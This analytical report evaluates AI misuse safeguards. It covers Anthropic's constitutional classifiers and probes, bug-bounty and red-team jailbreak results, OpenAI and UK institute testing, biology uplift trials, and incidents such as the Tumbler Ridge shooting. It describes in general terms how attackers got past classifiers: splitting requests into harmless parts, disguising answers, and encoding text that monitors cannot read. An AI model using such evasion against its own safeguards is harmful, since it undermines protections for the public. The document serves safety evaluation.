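But carelessness was common even in well-resourced organisations. The user linked to Chinese law enforcement openly asked ChatGPT to help discredit a foreign politician. Iranian propagandists hid their location from Anthropic but named their institutions in conversation. Some workers at Cambodian scam centres gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice. A safeguard that works only against careless people can therefore obstruct a state agency or a criminal business, at least for some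 tasks.

There is stronger evidence that refusals withheld particular kinds of help than that they stopped whole operations. In the cases described here, no refusal ended an operation on its own. This is partly because of how companies find cases, since they would rarely investigate someone who gave up after one refusal.

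## Anthropic's classifiers and the paid attempts to break them

The misuse reports describe people who got around a refusal, but not how much effort it took. Anthropic has published figures on effort for one set of safeguards, the classifiers that stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It paid outsiders to attack these classifiers, then reported how many hours the attackers spent and how far they got. This kind of testing is called red teaming, and a programme that pays for each flaw is called a bug bounty.

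The attackers were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to a whole range of forbidden questions. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Constitutional Classifiers* that this kind of jailbreak is the most likely to lead to real harm, because a novice trying to make a weapon would need help with many separate steps and could not tell a wrong answer from a right one.

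### From written rules to classifiers

Anthropic's researchers start with a list of rules, called a constitution, for what Claude may and may not help with. The rules on chemical weapons allow high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, but forbid help with acquiring or purifying restricted substances. Listing permitted subjects as well as forbidden ones reduces over-refusal.

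A language model without safety training then writes questions covering every category in the rules, with both harmless and harmful answers. Software creates variations by translating or paraphrasing these examples, or by rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. Another model invents new attacks, and the researchers add harmless questions from contractors.

Anthropic uses this data to fine-tune two language models as classifiers. The input classifier reads the user's message. The output classifier scores Claude's answer again after each new token, and if the score passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

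Training the output classifier means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(y,t_{1:T})=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NTP}}(t_{1:T})+\sum_{T'=1}^{T}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCE}}\big(y,\,p(y=1\mid t_{1:T'})\big).$$

$t_{1:T}$ is an answer of $T$ tokens, and $y$ is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. After the first $T'$ tokens, the classifier estimates the probability $p$ that the whole answer will be harmful. $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCE}}$ is a penalty that grows as $p$ gets further from $y$. The first term, with weight $\lambda$, keeps the model good at predicting ordinary text and steadies training. Because the sum includes an estimate after every token, the classifier learns to recognise a harmful answer from its opening.

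If a new danger appears, the researchers can change the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without retraining Claude.

### Results on synthetic attacks

Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), describes a test with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts. The prompts included many of the most effective known attacks and some designed to evade classifiers. Adding classifiers to a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%.

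Refusal training alone had therefore stopped only 14% of the attacks. Earlier tests found much lower rates of harmful answers, such as 3.9% for the much weaker OLMo 3 Instruct, but they used plainly worded requests. Anthropic chose attacks that tend to defeat refusal training. Sharma and colleagues also discarded prompts that failed to get a harmful answer from a model with no safety training. The 14% measures how well refusal training holds up against someone using well-developed jailbreaks, not what share of ordinary harmful requests Claude refused.

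A sample of prompts written by human attackers gives a similar picture of what each layer contributes:

| Protection | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None | About 16% |
| Refusal training | About 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Few of these attacks succeeded even against the unprotected model, probably because the attackers had changed their questions so much to get past the safeguards that the answers no longer contained what they wanted. Refusal training prevented about an eighth of the successes, and the input classifier prevented most of the rest.

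The classifiers increased the computing needed to run Claude by 23.7% and the share of conversations that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points. That is about 19 more refusals in the sample of 5,000 real conversations, which could be due to chance. The increase in refusals was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. These classifiers covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues used the same improved method with rules covering all four kinds of weapon, it wrongly flagged about 1.74% of real traffic.

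### The private bounty

Anthropic first tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to a private bounty programme, and 183 actively participated over two months. Participants received ten forbidden questions and a description of how the system worked, and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak. An answer counted if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as an unprotected model's answer. For most of the programme, participants could learn which of their answers had passed and then try once more.

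The published figure of more than 3,000 hours is conservative. Sharma and colleagues estimated the time from usage logs, which they corrected using participants' own reports, and got an average of 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

None of the 113 reports contained a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten questions. The jailbreaks in nine reports got answers to more than six questions at the half-detail standard. No jailbreak got more than five answers as detailed as an unprotected model's. Anthropic paid out $95,000, mostly for these partial successes.

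One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but it relied on a programming error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count this as a failure of the classifier. That is reasonable for evaluating the method, though a real attacker would still have obtained the answers.

The prototype was also far too strict for commercial use, refusing about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic. The bounty therefore showed that classifiers this strict could resist a great deal of effort to break them.

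### Partial jailbreaks

The software developer Simon Willison objected to the goal in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Willison, 2025), a post written on the day of the announcement. He was disappointed that only a single jailbreak that worked on every question would count as a break, and argued that a method that worked on some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps.

The detailed results partly support him. At the half-detail standard, four reports answered the hardest of the ten questions, and more than 30 answered the easiest. The participants as a group therefore got a passing answer to every question, and people who shared their methods could have assembled a full set without a universal jailbreak.

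Sharma and colleagues considered attackers who combine methods, but only combined methods from the same participant's reports. The most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six questions. The researchers also argue that many passing answers were less useful than their scores suggest. Some participants reworded a question until it sounded innocent, and others asked for very long answers, which earned points for breadth. A novice might have trouble finding the useful parts in them.

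How much a partial jailbreak helps an attacker depends on how many steps they need help with. Suppose a project has ten steps, and a partial jailbreak has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer to each. If the chances are independent, an attacker who needs help with all ten steps would get ten detailed answers only $0.6^{10}$, or 0.6%, of the time. One who needs help with only two would get both answers 36% of the time. Testing whether attackers can find a universal jailbreak is therefore a good way to measure protection against novices, but a weaker way to measure protection against people with some expertise.

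Willison also gave DeepSeek R1 the first question from Anthropic's public demo, which asked about precautions for handling a nerve agent. R1 answered confidently and added a disclaimer. Because the question was about safety, this is little evidence of how R1 would respond to more dangerous ones, but it is a small example of how displacement could happen.

### The public demo

Anthropic ran a separate public challenge from 3 to 10 February 2025. Participants had to work through eight questions on chemical weapons in order. Together, the 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats and spent an estimated 3,700 hours.

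On the third day, Anthropic announced prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Nobody finished in the first five days, but four participants, one of them a two-person team, finished in the last two days. The team used a universal jailbreak. Another participant used one that Anthropic considered borderline, because it needed parts of the answer to the last question and substantial changes for some of the others. The other two used methods that did not qualify as universal. Anthropic awarded both prizes and also paid the other two finishers, for a total of $55,000.

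The prototype withstood the private bounty in the sense that nobody found one jailbreak that worked on all ten questions, but the system in the public demo did not withstand its challenge. Anthropic later summarised the first generation's record as one bug bounty in which people found one universal jailbreak, without distinguishing the two tests.

Chance could explain the difference between these results. If attackers find universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate of $r$ per hour, the probability of finding none in $h$ hours is $e^{-rh}$. One success in 3,700 hours suggests a rate of 1/3,700 per hour. At that rate, attackers would find nothing in 3,000 hours about 44% of the time, so the private bounty could easily have ended differently with the same system and the same amount of work. This comparison is rough because the questions, prizes and participants also differed.

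Anthropic points out that the demo was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to try the instructions in a laboratory to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged for the whole week. In normal use, it could investigate people who repeatedly triggered them and fix known weaknesses.

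The grader made some mistakes. It declined to judge about 1% of submissions, and 0.26% would have had a different result on a second run. Most affected participants submitted again, so the errors probably had little effect on the outcome.

### A probe inside the model

Further tests of the first-generation design gave worse results. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. A method counted as high-risk if it got at least half the detail of an unprotected model on more than five of eight questions. Four of the 13 worked on all eight. The people who found them estimated that they had spent 27 hours on average.

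Some attackers broke a harmful request into harmless-looking parts for the model to put together. Others got the model to disguise its answer so that the output classifier didn't flag it. Both kinds of attack exploited the fact that one classifier checked only the question and the other only the answer.

These methods also made the model less useful. Without a disguise, Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a difficult multiple-choice science test. It scored 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. An attacker may get past the classifiers and receive bad advice. But the gap between the two attacks suggests that a better disguise would reduce accuracy less.

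Anthropic first switched to a single classifier that reads the question and answer together. In red teaming, it had less than half as many high-risk vulnerabilities per attempt, but it cost 50% more to run. To reduce the cost, Anthropic added a cheaper classifier that screens every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to the stronger classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable at this first stage because a flag leads to a second check, not a refusal.

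In the final version, the first check is a probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers that Claude already computes while it writes. At token $t$, the probe estimates the probability of harm as

$$p_t=\sigma(W^{\top}\psi_t+b),$$

where $\psi_t$ is a list of numbers from inside the model, $W$ gives each one a weight, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, as in InstructGPT's reward model. During training, the researchers averaged the weighted totals over 16 tokens, so that one odd word would not set off an alarm.

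The probe needs almost no extra computation because it reuses what the model has already computed. For Google's Gemma 3, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about eight billion for even a small separate classifier.

The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the stronger classifier. The system then combines the two scores, before conversion to probabilities, as

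$$z_{\mathrm{final}}=0.55\,z_{\mathrm{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\mathrm{classifier}},$$

and blocks the exchange if the result is too high. An attacker who fools the separate classifier still has to contend with the probe's score.

Cunningham and colleagues compared the versions in further red teaming:

| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computing cost, relative to first generation | Refusals in real traffic |
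|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Question and answer read together | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break the final version. They found one vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find, and none of their methods got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Anthropic estimates that applying the system to Claude Opus 4's traffic would increase computing by about 1%, compared with 23.7% for the original classifiers.

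The cost savings are beyond doubt, but the improvement in security is less certain. At the first generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce an average of $\mu=3.7$ high-risk vulnerabilities. The chance of finding one or none would be

$$e^{-\mu}(1+\mu)\approx 0.12,$$

so the final version might be no stronger than the first and simply have had a lucky test. Against the version with two classifiers in sequence, the same calculation gives 48%. The final version matched or beat the others at a small fraction of the cost, and that is a safer conclusion than that it is the hardest to break.

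The claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak also depends on the definition. Cunningham and colleagues describe a universal jailbreak in general as one that works on most questions in a subject, but they counted only methods that worked on all eight. The single high-risk vulnerability worked on at least six, so it met the general description. They disclose in a footnote that experts outside the bounty, using automated tools and a lot of effort, found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers in sequence. Bounty participants had found none for that version, so their failure to find one is weak evidence about what specialists can do.

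Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% reduction from the original classifiers' 0.38%. The reduction is about a third when measured more fairly, against the 0.073% rate of the first-generation system in the same study. The researchers had set that system's thresholds to refuse less. Both intermediate versions refused less than the final one. The 0.05% comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 conversations in which the system recorded what it would have blocked without blocking it. Some of the exchanges it flagged may have been harmful, so the refusal rate for harmless ones could be lower.

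### Two layers and shared weaknesses

Combining protections helps most when they fail on different attacks. Suppose refusal training misses a share $m_1$ of attacks and a classifier misses a share $m_2$. The share that gets past both is

$$P(\text{both miss})=m_1m_2+\rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two kinds of failure. If each layer misses 10%, the results for 1,000 attacks are:

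| Correlation between failures | Attacks that get past both layers |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10 |
| 0.2 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 55 |
| 1 (the same attacks defeat both) | 100 |

If the two layers fail independently, the second stops nine-tenths of the attacks that get past the first. If their failures have a correlation of 0.5, it stops less than half, and if they are perfectly correlated, it stops none. A correlation of only 0.2 nearly triples the number of successful attacks compared with independent failures.

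OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, shows that GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely to 94.3% of the most serious category of biology requests without other safeguards. In a different test, OpenAI's monitoring system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology content. About three attacks in 1,000 would get past both the model and the monitoring system if the two failed independently, or 52 if the same attacks defeated both. The real number is unknown because OpenAI tested them on different examples.

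OpenAI trains its model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail together. Anthropic's results suggest that a probe, which reads Claude's internal activations, can serve the same purpose. On a set of human jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores agreed less closely with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a small classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, although all of them were trained on much the same examples. The probe may respond to information in the activations that a classifier reading only the text does not have.

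Layers can also work in sequence, as in Anthropic's second generation. If both stages must flag an exchange before the system blocks it, a miss by either lets the exchange through. In the July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can use websites, OpenAI reported that the first stage of such a system recognised 96.0% of biology-related content and the second caught 83.8% of dangerous content in a difficult test. If the misses were independent, the two stages together would catch about 80%, less than either alone. Putting a cheap check before an expensive one saves money but can't catch more than the expensive one would alone. Anthropic's final version avoids part of this loss by setting the probe to send the second stage far more exchanges than the system finally blocks.

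All these calculations assume that attacks are chosen at random, which describes careless users better than determined ones. At a success rate of three in 1,000, someone trying random attacks would need about 330 attempts on average, compared with about 18 if refusal training were the only layer. That many failures are easy to notice, and the company may ban the account before an attack succeeds. But a skilled attacker learns from each failure and looks for a weakness that the layers share. If a disguise hides a request's meaning from both the refusal-trained model and the classifier, the two layers are likely to fail together, whatever the average correlation between their failures on other attacks.

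OpenAI's own attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol show both the value of a second layer and this risk. The company used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, then tested the best one on a set of hacking tasks. With blocking turned off, the model completed 83.0% of them, compared with its normal 83.6%, so the jailbreak had defeated refusal training with almost no loss of ability. With the other safeguards on, it completed 10.0%. After OpenAI strengthened those safeguards against this attack, the figure fell to zero, but that is weak evidence that they would stop a different attack.

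### Later bounties

Anthropic ran another private bounty in May 2025, on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with rewards of up to $25,000. When it ended, Anthropic (2025) announced that participants would move on to Claude Opus 4, but gave no results. Cunningham and colleagues have probably reported some results since, because their study tested the first-generation classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the version that read questions and answers together on Claude Opus 4. If those tests came from these bounties, participants found four universal jailbreaks for the first system and one, after 100 hours, for the second.

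OpenAI has run similar programmes for biology. *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) opened in July 2025 with a ten-level challenge for ChatGPT agent. The next month, *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got answers to ten questions, each in a new chat and without setting off moderation. It also offered $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answered using several prompts, which partly addresses Willison's objection. *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the questions to five and kept the top reward at $25,000.

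In July 2026, OpenAI made the programme permanent and private, and doubled the reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI does not appear to have announced whether anyone has won a top prize. The higher reward could mean that nobody had succeeded and OpenAI wanted to attract better attackers, or that people had succeeded and it wanted to find more flaws. These bounties may help OpenAI to fix its safeguards, but outsiders cannot use them to judge how strong the safeguards are without knowing how many people took part, how many hours they spent and how many attempts succeeded.

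### The UK institute's tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute also tests these systems, working with several developers and trying to break their safeguards as an attacker would. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. The institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in both. Breaking the first system took them 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The second took more than seven hours and required a new method, about 40 times as much work. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

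This is good evidence that a recent system can be much harder to break than an earlier one, and the institute has no product to sell. But the comparison covers only two systems, which the institute does not name, and the times are how long its own experts took to break them. The test also measures whether the model complied, and the institute notes that a compliant answer may be inaccurate or too difficult for a novice to use.

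The institute found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, and these jailbreaks reliably produced forbidden information almost as accurate as a similar model would give without safeguards. Seven hours is also not much time for an organisation that wants a weapon, although it is probably enough to put off a casual user.

Progress was also uneven. Simple, widely known jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. Even on well-protected systems, jailbreaks for subjects other than biology were often much easier to find, and the systems answered some harmful requests without a jailbreak. Developers may build a classifier for a single subject, as Anthropic did for weapons, and that classifier doesn't block harmful requests about other subjects. The institute reported the least progress for open-weight models, whose users can remove the safeguards.

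The institute's work with OpenAI had similarly uneven results. Before the release of ChatGPT agent in July 2025, the institute found seven universal attacks on the biology safeguards over four rounds of testing, and OpenAI fixed all seven. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, spent 40 hours testing the same product and found three weaknesses that let attacks past some layers of the safeguards but not all. FAR.AI judged it more resistant to biological jailbreaks than comparable models it had tested.

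A year later, the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its tests on GPT-5.6, often within hours. The jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact, unlike the disguises that had made Claude much less accurate in science. OpenAI worked to fix the specific attacks before launch, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. Its testers had advantages that real attackers lack, including OpenAI's exact policy wording, the monitor's written reasoning and immediate feedback from the classifiers, so the times are best read as how long a well-informed expert needs.

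In February 2026 the AI Security Institute also announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

The institute found little relation between a model's capability and its resistance to attack. In results from a public competition in which people attacked AI agents, differences in capability, measured by GPQA score, accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance ($R^2$ = 0.097). The competition covered many kinds of harmful request, so the result may not hold for biology classifiers in particular. The institute says that a more capable model can even be easier to attack if its monitor is weaker, because the attacker and the model may be able to communicate in a language or code that the monitor does not understand. It concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into building and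 testing them.

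## Whether fewer harmful answers meant fewer people harmed

Bounties and red teaming measure how hard it is to get a dangerous answer out of a chatbot, and figures from real use measure how often it gives a bad one. Neither measures what happens to people after the conversation ends. Whether fewer harmful answers mean fewer injuries depends on how many people use the chatbot, what they do with the answers and where else they can get help.

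### The harm calculation

For one type of conversation over a given period, the expected harm is

$$H=N\times u\times q\times s.$$

$N$ is the number of relevant conversations, and the unsafe rate $u$ is the share of them that get a harmful answer. $q$ is the chance that such an answer leads to injury or loss, and $s$ is the average severity of that injury or loss. Safety training mainly reduces $u$.

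OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 update reduced bad answers about self-harm by 65%. After a reduction of that size, total harm returns to its old level once the number of relevant conversations has grown by a factor of $1/0.35$, or about 2.9. Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 such conversations a month and answers 10% of them badly, and one bad answer in 1,000 leads to an injury. If the rate of bad answers falls to 3.5% while the number of conversations triples, injuries rise from 10 a month to 10.5.

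The update would still have helped, because without it the 300,000 conversations would have led to 30 injuries. So a company that reports a lower rate and a critic who points to a higher total may both be right. Growth in use matters little in the weeks around an update, but at 5% a month it would cancel a 65% reduction in the rate in a little under two years.

The chance that an unsafe answer leads to injury may also change when the rate of unsafe answers does. Suppose 900 of 1,000 unsafe answers go to curious people, who have a 0.1% chance of hurting someone, and 100 go to determined people, who have a 2% chance. The expected number of injuries is 2.9. If training prevents 90% of the unsafe answers to the curious and 10% of those to the determined, unsafe answers fall by 82% but injuries by only 35%. This pattern is plausible for misuse, since refusal training works better on plain requests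 than on disguised ones. For people in distress, injuries could fall by more than unsafe answers, because OpenAI's models are most reliable when someone mentions suicide explicitly, which may be when a bad answer does the most damage.

A safe answer doesn't reduce the risk to zero either. The harm that an improvement prevents is

$$\Delta H=N\,(u_0-u_1)\,(q_1-q_0)\,s,$$

where $u_0$ and $u_1$ are the unsafe rates before and after the improvement, $q_1$ is the chance of injury after an unsafe answer, and $q_0$ is the chance after a safe one. If a refused user can do just as much damage without the chatbot, $q_1$ and $q_0$ are equal and the refusal prevents nothing.

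### Uplift trials in biology

Uplift trials give some idea of the gap between $q_1$ and $q_0$, because they compare people with and without AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. It recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without instructors on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one used in gene therapy.

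The researchers gave 77 randomly chosen participants access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and gave the other 76 the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial roughly compares a less guarded chatbot with no chatbot.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, though that difference could be due to chance. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, perhaps because it's easier to learn to handle cells by watching someone do it.

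The trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit from AI. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues later added an analysis that pooled the tasks, and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

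AI helped much more with work at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested biology novices on eight sets of problems relevant to biological weapons, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written and multiple-choice questions, using AI on some questions but not others. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did the coding tasks. Novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). With AI, they also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that experts had tried.

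AI therefore seems to have supplied knowledge more readily than practical skill. If it multiplies someone's chance of success by $R$, withholding it prevents a share $1-1/R$ of the successes:

| Estimate of $R$ | Successes that withholding AI would prevent |
|---|---|
| 0.74 (lower limit in the laboratory trial) | None |
| 1.42 (central estimate in the laboratory trial) | 30% |
| 2.62 (upper limit in the laboratory trial) | 62% |
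| 4.16 (computer tasks, if accuracy led to success) | 76% |

Even a 30% reduction could be valuable for a weapon that might kill thousands of people, because $s$ would be large. But an attack requires much more than success at a laboratory task. Hong and colleagues did not test whether participants could obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the tasks into one project. Both groups also used models from 2025. Today's models are more capable, so the true value of $R$ may be higher, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

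The calculation also assumes that safeguards stop chatbots from giving the help. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with potentially dangerous uses, so the safeguards evidently did little to hinder them. However, only 11% used Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had given a stricter safety designation. Questions from a test set may also look more innocent than a real attacker's.

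The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* cites a Wall Street Journal report that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons or poisons, and that some had received step-by-step guides. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not report them to the authorities, so probably nobody checked what these people did next. Without follow-up, nobody can estimate $q$ even for users the company has identified.

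### Displacement to other tools

If a share $d$ of refused users get equally good help elsewhere and the rest give up, refusals prevent only a share $1-d$ of the harm that answering would have caused. A 65% reduction in unsafe answers would then reduce harm by about 33% if half the refused users got help elsewhere, and by 6.5% if nine-tenths did.

The clearest evidence of where people turn when chatbots refuse concerns sexual images of children. In 2025, analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such images online and works to have them removed, assessed 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) describes open-source models, which can run on a person's own computer, as the "tool of choice" for offenders who make this material. On one dark-web forum, analysts found 202 models adapted for this purpose.

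Some of these forums advise members not to use cloud services such as xAI's Grok Imagine, and some ban anyone who does. Members avoid hosted services mainly because they fear surveillance and leaving data that could identify them. Stronger refusals in a hosted chatbot would therefore prevent few of these people's images. Monitoring may deter them more than refusal training does, but it may also make detection harder by pushing them towards private tools.

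Members of dark-web forums are probably more determined than most people who misuse an image tool. Casual users, like many of those who asked Grok to undress women, are easier to stop, but they can also use "nudify" apps, which are built to remove clothing from photos. The IWF report also describes a case in Spain in which 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims of such apps. Nobody seems to have measured how many people turn to one after a general chatbot refuses them.

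The alternatives may also be worse for a while. The same report cites an estimate that open-source models are several months behind commercial ones, with the gap narrowing. If the best hosted model refuses a request, a determined user may therefore have to wait only a few months for equally good output.

Reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) are less useful for tracing where AI images come from. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, the company sent 126,597 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026. A report may concern an image that a user uploaded or a request that the model refused, so the total doesn't show how many abusive images OpenAI's tools made.

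### Rising incident counts

Incident databases record events in the world, unlike benchmarks, but their contents depend mostly on what journalists choose to investigate. One entry in the AI Incident Database, a public collection, is based on an NBC News report that people could bypass ChatGPT's safeguards to get weapons instructions. The report is evidence of a weakness but involves no injury, so a total that combines such entries with deaths and frauds has no clear meaning.

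Incident counts also grow with use and press attention. If the number of users doubles and the share of incidents that journalists report rises by half, the count triples even if the risk per conversation stays the same. Most counts combine products with very different safeguards, including some with none.

The size of the increase also depends on what is counted. According to IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026), the number of reports containing realistic AI-generated material rose from 193 in 2024 to 491 in 2025. But the number of images and videos rose by only 14%, to 8,029, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). Videos alone rose from 13 to 3,443. If the total includes all those videos, the number of still images fell by about 35%, from roughly 7,000 to 4,600.

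IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* page explains that the video total depends partly on where analysts search and what the public reports. It also mentions the growing availability of open-source video models in 2025. If those models caused most of the increase, the increase would be weak evidence about safeguards on commercial chatbots.

Lawsuits have a similar problem, because one event can produce many of them. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* that the company had reached that total by early September 2026. Thirty of these were new suits over a single school shooting in Canada. The sudden increase reflects how many people the shooting affected and isn't evidence that ChatGPT suddenly became less safe.

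### Shootings and OpenAI's new limits

The shooting took place in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. An 18-year-old killed two relatives at home and then five children and a teacher at a secondary school. DW reported that OpenAI had detected and banned the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised for this.

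The ban did not keep the shooter off ChatGPT. paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that the company found the second account only after police had named the shooter. OpenAI's monitoring had correctly identified a dangerous person, but it led only to a ban that was easy to evade.

ChatGPT's role in the attack is still disputed. Victims' families and the government of British Columbia are suing OpenAI, claiming that it knew about dangerous conversations and failed to act, according to *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* (Kitson, 2026). *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (Winnipeg Free Press, 2026) describes a Mother Jones article that presents what it says are the shooter's conversations without disclosing its sources. Even if the transcripts are authentic, they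 could not show whether the attack would have happened without ChatGPT.

The same question arises over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. A survivor claims that ChatGPT helped plan it, as Sutton (2026) reported in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*. OpenAI argued in response to a suit over the shooting that it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

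OpenAI trained ChatGPT to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could enable violence. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, published in April 2026, also describes how automatic systems flag conversations for trained reviewers. The company says it notifies the police when a conversation suggests an imminent and credible risk to others, even if the user has not named a target, a method and a time.

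On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced stricter limits on ChatGPT. Reuters linked them to growing scrutiny of how AI companies protect young users and detect threats (*OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026). ChatGPT will withhold practical information about weapons and security systems from teenagers, even if their questions seem harmless. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will also give users of all ages less detail about past mass attacks and will not reconstruct them. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation with someone who seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause the account if this happens repeatedly.

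The limits will probably reduce the number of dangerous answers but also increase over-refusal, since they apply to people with no violent intent. Their effect on violence is harder to predict. OpenAI will withhold details of past attacks even when other websites provide them, so a determined user may search elsewhere. Ending conversations could do more to prevent violence if long exchanges strengthen a person's fixation, as they seem to strengthen some delusions.

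Dangerous users are also hard to recognise. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford whom Kitson quotes, says current technology cannot reliably distinguish a writer plotting a fictional murder from someone planning a real one. He thinks only patterns of behaviour over several sessions can reveal a credible threat.

OpenAI said it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, and that referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company gave no figures for earlier quarters and did not say how many referrals led to arrests. One of OpenAI's two examples is a farmer in Brazil whom police accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody, and his lawyer denies that he is guilty. The referral may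 have saved the child's life, but no one can know what the man would have done without it.

Mass attacks are also too rare for a short trend to show whether the new limits prevented any. Suppose an average of ten attacks a year involved ChatGPT and the limits had no effect. If the attacks happened independently, there would still be about a 7% chance of five or fewer in the next year, which would look as if the limits had at least halved the number.

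### Harms that refusal training does not target

Chatbots sometimes give harmful answers to reasonable requests, such as a question about chest pain. In the 2025 NOHARM study, researchers asked 31 language models for recommendations on 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor had consulted a specialist. The worst model's advice carried a risk of severe harm in about 22% of cases.

About three-quarters of the errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test. Training a model to say less about medicine could make omissions more common. The best models also did better than generalist doctors, so a refusal might sometimes deprive a patient of good advice. NOHARM measured the quality of recommendations and did not follow patients, so it cannot be used to estimate $q$ either.

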